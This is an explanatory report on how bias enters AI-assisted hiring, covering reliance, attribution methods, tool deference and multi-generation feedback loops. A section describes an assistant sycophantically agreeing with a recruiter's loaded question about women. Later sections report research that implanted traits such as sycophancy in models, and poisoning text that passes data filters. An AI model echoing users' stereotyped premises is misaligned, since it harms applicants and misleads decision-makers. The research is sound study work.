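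Retraining comparisons need several runs of each version because scores vary between random seeds. Itzhak and colleagues found that bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did, so a developer used to comparing models on accuracy may underestimate the noise. Training each version five times instead of once lowers the 3.4-point threshold for stereotype scores in the small Pythia models to roughly 3.4/√5, or 1.5 points.

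*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, 2024) proposes testing how much people rely on a model's recommendations by randomizing, for each case, whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation. The results show how people decide with and without it. Since the model can produce a recommendation for every case, the experiment also shows what would happen if the model decided alone.

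*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* shows why the random assignment matters. It covers 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each arrangement, the researchers divided the selection rate for women in the CV database by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates. The ratio averaged 0.699 for the top of the automated list, 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the list, and 0.854 for those who looked at it before searching for themselves.

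Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, often according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed to fill, so the two groups of vacancies may have differed from the start. The automated list averaged 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked, which implies roughly 0.68 for the rest. The lists therefore differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter acted, and the recruiters' results for the two groups differ by only 0.04. This weakens the evidence that people and software together choose more fairly than people alone.

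The study gives better evidence about what recruiters did with the list. The candidates they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, so the recruiters were not simply approving the top names. But the comparison cannot explain why the automated list favoured men. The researchers suggest that the software learned from choices recruiters had made when they could still see names and photographs. To test this, they would have to retrain it on different choices. Some of the imbalance may also reflect the mix of vacancies, because the ratios compare women and men across the whole database rather than among people qualified for each job.

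In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, the neutral recommendations were a further control. Without them, a change caused by seeing any recommendation could have been mistaken for an effect of the bias.

### Three repairs that add up to too much

Suppose the recruiter's firm has run its tests. Given a balanced set of equally qualified applicants, the model recommends one group more often by 4 percentage points. The firm's index adds another 6. Reviewers follow the advice 90% of the time and otherwise choose equally from both groups, so:

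final gap = share of advice followed × (model's skew + index's skew) = 0.9 × (4 + 6) = 9 points

If the interface made reviewers record their own decision before showing them the advice, they would follow the advice only 30% of the time. The table gives the final gap after every combination of repairs.

| Repaired | Final gap | Points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × (4 + 6) = 9 | 0 |
| Model | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 3.6 |
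| Index | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Interface | 0.3 × (4 + 6) = 3 | 6 |
| Model and index | 0 | 9 |
| Model and interface | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Index and interface | 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 | 7.8 |
| All three | 0 | 9 |

The three single repairs remove 3.6, 5.4 and 6 points. These add up to 15, so they cannot be shares of a 9-point gap. The model and index account for all 9 points between them, because their skews add. The interface multiplies those skews and adds none of its own, so repairing both the model and the index would also remove the 6 points that repairing the interface removes.

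The effects of repairing each source separately can also add up to less than the whole disparity. Suppose older applicants send more scanned documents, the index skips scans, and the model would reject any scans it received as unreadable. If only the index is repaired, the model rejects the scans. If only the model is repaired, the scans still never reach it. Neither repair alone reduces the disparity, but making both removes it. A source may therefore contribute to a disparity even when repairing it alone changes nothing.

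### Averaging over the order of repairs

If the firm makes all three repairs one after another, they remove 9 points in total, but the number each one removes depends on the order.

| Order of repairs | Model | Index | Interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, index, interface | 3.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Model, interface, index | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Index, model, interface | 3.6 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Index, interface, model | 1.2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
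| Interface, model, index | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 |
| Interface, index, model | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 |
| **Average** | **2.4** | **3.6** | **3.0** |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the method in 1951 to divide the gains of a group among its members. They always add up to the total. Two sources that have the same effect in every combination get equal shares, and a source that never makes a difference gets nothing.

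Researchers already use the method on disparities. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) divides a single model's disparity among the causal paths that lead from group membership to the prediction. In hiring, one path might run from gender through career breaks to the score, and another through the applicant's choice of words. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) proves that a causal path's Shapley value is the effect of removing that path, averaged over every order in which the paths can be removed.

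Shapley values divide the 9 points among the sources without favouring any order of repair. That could be useful if three suppliers had agreed to share the cost of a settlement, but a source's share does not predict what repairing it will achieve. The interface's share is 3.0 points, for example, but repairing it does not remove exactly 3.0 points in any of the six orders.

A manager who can afford only one repair needs the table of single repairs instead. Changing the interface removes the most disparity, 6 points, although its Shapley value is lower than the index's. A manager with money for two repairs should repair the model and the index rather than the interface, because that closes the gap completely. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* proposes dividing the reduction in disparity by the predictive accuracy lost, and a firm could also divide it by the money or staff time spent.

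The shares also depend on which repaired version the existing system is compared with. The interface gets 3.0 points because its repaired version has a reliance of 30%. If the repair instead hid the advice altogether, reliance would fall to zero and the shares would be 1.8 points for the model, 2.7 for the index and 4.5 for the interface, even though the existing system would be the same.

*Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes an alternative that follows one causal order instead of averaging over all orders, so it needs only four of the eight combinations. In the assistant, the index acts before the model, and the model before the reviewer. If the firm makes the repairs in that order, the method attributes 5.4 points to the index, 3.6 to the model and none to the interface. If the firm starts from a fully repaired system and puts the faults back in the same order, the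 method attributes 1.8 points to the index, 1.2 to the model and 6 to the interface. The result therefore depends on whether the firm repairs the faults or puts them back.

Eight combinations are few enough to measure, and the firm should measure them if it can, because the formula relies on two assumptions that can fail in real systems. It assumes that the skews of the model and the index add together, and that reviewers follow the advice equally often for both groups. The noise term in the linear retrieval equation shows that the first assumption can fail.

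Shapley values can divide a disparity even when its causes are joint. In the certificate and work-history example, changing either the data or the learner removed the whole 20-point gap, so each would be assigned 10 points. This equal split is a convention, since no experiment would show that the data alone caused 10 points of the gap.

### An embedder with stereotypes of its own

An embedder's skew can be both retrieval bias and training-data inheritance, and each can be tested separately. Suppose a firm searches job applications with an embedder that places "engineer" closer to men's names than to women's. If the firm replaces the embedder but keeps the same applications in the index, and most of the search's skew disappears, the skew was retrieval bias. If the developer then changes the training text and retrains the original embedder, and the skew shrinks, it was also training-data inheritance.

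The two labels should not appear as separate entries in a calculation like the one above, where the same points would count twice.

Training text can produce such a skew. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned their embedder to prefer documents about women, its gender bias rose from −0.52 to as high as 1.00, the maximum. That result doesn't show where the original −0.52 came from. The collection may have contained more documents about men, or the embedder may have inherited a preference for them.

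### A model that trusts its tools

Language models increasingly use other software and can rely on it too much. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked eleven model configurations to judge whether code had security flaws. The code came in pairs, one version with a flaw and one with the flaw repaired, with notes from a code-analysis tool, some of which were deliberately false.

False assurances that a missing safety check was present lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy. The models disputed false alarms far more often than false assurances, apparently because an alarm prompted them to look for the check.

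This deference closely resembles automation bias, and Liu and Gao make the same comparison. But this report defines automation bias as a tendency in people, so it attributes a model's deference to the generator. The distinction is useful because the two need different tests and remedies. To test for a model's deference, an engineer changes the tool's report and leaves the application as it was. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably make the models more careful, and the best one failed when Liu and Gao tried it on new code. Checking each note in a separate step, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not statistically significant.

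Liu and Gao trained no models, so they could not determine why the models defer. The models may have learned to defer from text by people who trust such tools, or from later training that rewards using the material in the prompt. Code is also easier to check than an application, which rarely includes proof that a certificate is genuine.

In hiring, a model's deference to a tool produces a disparity if the tool makes more mistakes for some groups of applicants than others, for instance if a program that verifies qualifications fails more often on foreign ones. How much of this skew reaches the decision also depends on how often reviewers follow the model. If the model passes on 80% of the tool's skew and reviewers follow the model 90% of the time, 72% of the skew reaches the decision.

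### A loaded question

A recruiter asks the assistant, "Why might the women on this list struggle with the travel?" The assistant replies that several of them may have family commitments. The bias began with the recruiter's question, which is not one of the four sources. The search may have been fair, and the recruiter has not yet relied on anything.

The model could still have answered that nothing in the applications suggests a problem. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with the user's views sycophancy. This tendency is a property of the model and may come from its training data or from raters who reward agreeable answers.

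The firm can separate the recruiter's contribution from the model's by asking the same loaded question about men. Suppose the assistant mentions family commitments for 5% of women and 5% of men after a neutral question, and for 60% of women after the loaded one. If the loaded question also produces 60% for men, the model repeats the premise equally for both sexes, and the disparity arises because recruiters ask the question only about women. If it produces 20% for men, the model repeats the premise more readily for women and adds a stereotype to the recruiter's. The firm should give the model the same applications each time, because a loaded question can also change what the search finds.

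Such a question leads to a disparity, which here means a systematic difference, only if recruiters ask it regularly. A recruiter who believes the answer because it matches what they already thought is showing confirmation bias more than automation bias.

### Tracing an output to training text

Retraining a model once for every suspect document would take too much computation, so researchers have developed less demanding ways to link an output to the training text that may have influenced it. The most literal method, used by *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), is to find passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data. For one OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

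The tool is fast because its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the tool can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It keeps the matches that are longest and use the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of typical length, and shows up to ten documents for each.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output. Suppose a note calls a female applicant "a warm and supportive presence", and the tool finds the phrase in some old reference letters. The model could have picked up the phrase there, but the match does not show that the letters taught it to describe women this way more often than men. The tool's preference for rare wording also makes it less useful for research on bias, since a stereotype usually rests on common words, such as "nurse" and "she", spread over many sentences.

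Counting words across a whole corpus, as Thaler and colleagues did for occupations, works better for such associations. Counts can also rule out an explanation, though they cannot establish a cause. For example, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* found that the surplus of female words was too small to explain a model's shift towards women.

Influence functions come closer to the causal question. They estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training example were removed and the model retrained, without doing the retraining. The calculation uses gradients, lists of numbers that show how each weight should change to make a given text more probable:

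influence of example z on output q ≈ gradient(q) · H⁻¹ · gradient(z)

H describes how the model's average loss curves around its current weights. The simplest version leaves out H, multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds the products. In a model with two weights, gradients of (0.6, 0.8) for the output and (0.8, 0.6) for the example give an influence of 0.96, because training on the example pushes the weights in nearly the direction that would make the output more likely. If the example's gradient is (0.8, −0.6) instead, the influence is zero.

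In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked these estimates against retraining. They chose a grammatical pattern, such as the agreement between "boy" and "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". They trained one small model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that showed the pattern. They then looked at which training sentences the influence functions ranked highest for the test sentences that only the model trained on the full corpus got right.

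On average, the methods favoured the sentences that mattered, but their individual rankings were less dependable. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples contained the pattern. The figure was at most 30% for "himself" and "herself", where a plain word search found the right sentences every time, and at most 35% for facts such as Paris being the capital of France. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two halves, and 19% mentioned both.

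These other sentences are not all mistakes, since one like "The boy hurt his knee" could teach a model which pronouns go with "boy" even without containing "himself". Facts have indirect support too. Like Nadkarni and colleagues, Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of the learning remained after they removed the sentences that supported a fact. Accuracy on facts the corpus covered fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the other. They used one seed and GPT-2-type models, and larger models may behave differently.

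*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two common tests of an attribution method. One is whether the method ranks known supporting examples first, and the other is whether it predicts the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data. The second is more useful to a developer who wants to reduce a disparity, because the developer plans to change the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the examples. The estimates are best used to choose which text to alter before retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying directly on the estimates could lead to unwarranted blame or the removal of harmless data.

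Other methods trace an output to parts of the model instead of to its training text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, gave models prompts such as "The gender of this sensitive person is" and calculated how much each neuron just before the output contributed to a confident guess about the person's group. Holding the most influential neurons at a constant value reduced stereotyping without retraining and with little loss of general performance. However, finding these neurons does not show whether the stereotype came from the training text, the model's design or chance.

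### What closed models prevent

The developers of leading models rarely disclose their training data, so outside researchers cannot count the associations in it, search it for matching passages or retrain the model on an altered version. A developer could do all three privately. Liu and colleagues note that their tool works for any model whose provider has access to the full training data.

Most causal evidence about training comes from small open models. Even with these, Itzhak and colleagues describe pretraining the same model on different corpora as costly and unrealistic, so they swapped the instruction data instead. Yahia and colleagues could compare 25 data recipes because other researchers had already trained and released the models, each with about a billion weights.

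Small models also limit what researchers can measure. Yahia and colleagues wanted to use the BBQ questions throughout training, but early versions of the models often failed to produce a valid answer, even after seeing five worked examples, so the researchers used sentence pairs instead. The best evidence about when a stereotype forms therefore comes from a test that does not closely resemble ranking job applicants, run on models that no firm would use to rank them.

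A firm that rents a closed model can still run most of the tests in the table. It can change the index, the embedder, the order of applicants and the interface, and it can give the same applications to a competing model. If one model shows a skew of 4 points and another shows a skew of 1, the firm can switch without knowing whether the difference came from the training data or the design. Liu and Gao point out that providers can change a closed model without changing its interface, so the firm should record the version and repeat the baseline measurement alongside every test to check that the model is still the same.

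## How the sources reinforce one another over time

An AI assistant for recruiters may store its notes on applicants in the same database it searches. Suppose it describes a woman as warm and supportive in one note, then retrieves that note when ranking applicants for a later vacancy. The language model's biased wording is now stored in the database and used as evidence for the new ranking.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe a similar loop at the scale of society, in which biased output shapes people's decisions and the outcomes of those decisions end up in the text and feedback that developers use to train the next model. They conclude that biases "compound across generations" of models. They cite the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues for the effect on people, but they cite no study of how the outcomes affect the next model.

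| Link | What it requires |
|---|---|
| From output to people | People act on the skewed output, or absorb the skew into their own judgement and writing |
| From new text to search results | Indexes include the text, and retrievers find it |
| From new text to a training corpus | Crawlers collect the text, and developers' filters keep it |
| From corpus to next model | The text is a large enough share of the corpus, and training passes on its skew |

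Model-written web pages can skip the first link, since they reach the web without changing anyone's mind.

### Biases that people keep

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether following biased advice changes people's own judgement or whether they return to it once the advice stops. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

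Another 50 people did 150 trials alone, then 300 in which they saw the network's answer only after giving their own, so they could not simply copy it. The share of "more sad" among these first answers rose from 49.9% when they worked alone to 56.3% with the network, and reached 61.4% in the last block. A group that saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot retrained it on labels that were accurate except for a three-point lean towards "more sad", its bias stayed at three points. When the labels were random with the same lean, it classified every set as more sad. If a set gives no clue to its label, the best guess is always the more common label. A firm's hiring records may have the same effect if past decisions had little to do with the applications.

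In an experiment closer to hiring, participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the White man 32.4% of the time. They then viewed pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men, and afterward chose the White man 38.2% of the time. The rate did not rise in a control group that viewed abstract patterns.

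Glickman and Sharot leave open how long such effects last. They also did not train a new network on the answers of people influenced by the first one, so the experiment does not test whether the effect carries over to the next model. The influence can also be beneficial. When people worked with an accurate algorithm on another task, their own estimates became more accurate.

### Model-written pages in search results

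Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. They could collect the text of 19,154 of these pages, and a detector classified about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share ranged from 7.3% for ChatGPT's sources to 27.8% for Copilot's.

The true overall share may be higher because the detector, which made no errors on 400 test texts, missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited and never misclassified human writing, the share would be about 23% (16/0.69).

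Even that would not show that AI search favours model-written text, as some retrievers do. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated how common such text is on the web from 5.1 million Common Crawl pages, correcting for detectors' errors. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. The figure was 33% for English-only pages and about 6% for US government sites, which AI search cites often. The audit and the web estimate differ in date and in what they count, so the comparison is rough.

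Neither study measured whether the pages were biased. A page that a person wrote and a chatbot polished counts as AI-edited in the web estimate, but it may be no more biased than the original draft.

### From the web to a training corpus

The share of web pages with AI-generated text has risen by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025, but developers filter what crawlers collect. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools that lead crawlers into mazes of machine-generated pages. When its researchers reproduced the filters of the FineWeb corpus, only 3.0% of the archived maze pages passed. They also searched more than 443 million documents in the released corpus and found one such page.

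The maze text's 3% survival rate probably doesn't apply to chatbot prose, because the maze text came from a simple statistical program and made little sense, whereas a language model writes fluently. Text from published poisoning attacks, which plant harmful material in training data, passed the filters about as often as clean text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* therefore recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from.

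Developers also add model-written text on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes models rephrasing web text for pretraining, and one setup produced 10.5 million documents written as tutorials. Here the developer knows which documents a model wrote and can measure their skew before training on them.

### How quickly a skew could grow

A simple recurrence shows what the last link requires. Let s be the skew of a corpus in percentage points, a the factor by which a model multiplies that skew in its output, and p the share of the next corpus that consists of model output. If the rest of the next corpus has the same skew as the previous corpus, then:

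next skew = p × a × s + (1 − p) × s

Suppose the skew is s = 10 points, the model amplifies it by a factor of a = 1.2, and model output makes up a share p = 0.5 of the next corpus. The skew then rises to 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 points, and to 12.1 after another round. If model output is only a tenth of the corpus, the skew rises to 10.2 and then 10.4.

This assumes that the skew in the other text grows along with the skew in the corpus, which would happen if the corpus influenced how people write. If developers instead fill the rest of each corpus with human text whose skew stays at 10 points, the second term becomes (1 − p) × 10 and the growth stops.

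| Model share and other text | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half, other text drifts | 11.0 | 12.1 | 25.9 | none |
| A tenth, other text drifts | 10.2 | 10.4 | 12.2 | none |
| Half, human text stays at 10 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| A tenth, human text stays at 10 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 10.2 |

A percentage-point gap cannot grow forever, so "none" just means that the formula sets no limit. The limits hold only if human text keeps its share of the corpus. If a developer keeps adding model output to the same archive, p rises, and at a = 1.2 the limit disappears once p reaches 83%. If a model reduces the skew of its data, so that a = 0.8, and model output makes up half the corpus, the skew falls from 10 points to 9 and then 8.1.

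Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a related limit. In their setting, each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than δ, the total amplification stays within:

δ × (m + k)/m

The limit is 2δ when people supply half of the new labels and 5δ when they supply only a fifth.

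A limit on how much bias can grow may be too high to be useful. Taori and Hashimoto used photographs of activities for which about 70% of the labels were female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time, so the gap, δ, was about 20 points. Even a limit of 2δ above the original 70% would be about 110%, which no model could exceed. After 16 rounds in which people supplied half of the new labels, the model predicted "female" 95% of the time.

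Their results for text depended on how the model chose its words. They fine-tuned GPT-2 for 13 rounds, with the model writing four-fifths of the new examples. When the model sampled words from its predicted probabilities, the share of toxic output did not change, and the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable continuation instead, that number rose from 2.5 to 5.7. A decoding method that exaggerates a pattern in one model's output can therefore pass the exaggeration on to the next model trained on that output.

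### Training models on their own output

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested whether gender bias grows in this way. They trained a model with half a billion weights on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. In each of five further rounds, the model completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, and they trained it on the results. After each round, they tested how accurately it identified the profession in real biographies. Their bias score is the average, across professions, of the squared difference between the model's accuracy for men and for women.

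The score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, but stayed at about 11 to 13 when the model was repeatedly trained on only human text. Differences grew in the stereotyped direction for professions such as nurse and professor. But when the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth. By then the model did no better than guessing on a test of general knowledge.

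Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general abilities seriously decline. The first rise in bias in the main run fits this conclusion, but the largest came in the fourth round, after the knowledge score had fallen from 42% to 36%. On the gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, the stereotype score ended slightly lower than it began. The model was also very small, and its training text after the first stage contained no complete human biographies, so the loop would be weaker for developers who mix in human text.

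*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence against the routine growth of traits when one model's output trains the next. ("Idempotent" means that repeating a step changes nothing further.) The researchers gave models traits such as sycophancy or contempt for humanity, had each model generate text, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on that text. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of 270 runs with free-form documents, and in the rest it mostly persisted or faded. In similar runs with chat replies, growth usually disappeared when they repeated the training with a new random seed.

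Growth was much more reliable when preference training continued from the latest model's weights, with each round rewarding that model's replies over the original model's. Restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented the growth. A company that keeps updating one model on ratings from users who enjoy agreement could create similar conditions.

The two studies found different results when each round restarted from the same model. In the experiment by Proskurina and colleagues, the bias score still rose to 17.9 or 18.9. They measured an existing gender bias across many professions, whereas Roe and colleagues implanted conspicuous traits and counted only rises of at least 15 points out of 100. A small but steady increase in the disparity between groups could fall below that threshold. Running both measures on the same models, with several seeds, would show whether it does.

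Inductive bias can also accumulate in such a loop, because each new learner adds its own preference to data that an earlier learner has already shaped. Roe and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Ren and colleagues that repeated training always amplifies a model's initial preferences. The mostly stable runs suggest that real training often departs from the theory's conditions.

### Do biases compound across model generations?

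Marin-Llobet and colleagues support their claim partly with evidence that many biases are stronger in newer or larger models. That evidence doesn't isolate the loop's effect, because a larger model can learn a stereotype better than a smaller one from the same corpus. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI text was still rare on the web in early 2023, so it cannot explain much of the difference between models trained before then.

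Not all biases grow, as Gao and colleagues' hiring audit found in later models. If post-training removed the early preference for White names, it interrupted the loop for that bias. Compounding is more plausible for signals that developers seldom test, such as dialect, but Törnberg ran only one round of tests, which cannot show whether the dialect penalty is growing.

None of these studies traces a bias from a deployed model, through people's decisions or published text, into a later model. To do that, researchers would need to measure a bias in the first model, identify that model's output in the later model's training data, and train the later model both with and without that output. Marin-Llobet and colleagues want developers to keep old models available and disclose their data sources, which would make such a test easier.

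A firm can test its own smaller loop sooner. It can label every note the assistant writes, run the same search with and without those notes in the index, and compare the shortlists. If it plans to retrain the assistant on past hiring decisions, it should also have recruiters decide a random sample of applications without the assistant. Those decisions may also be biased, but they give the firm a human baseline that the assistant has influenced less directly.
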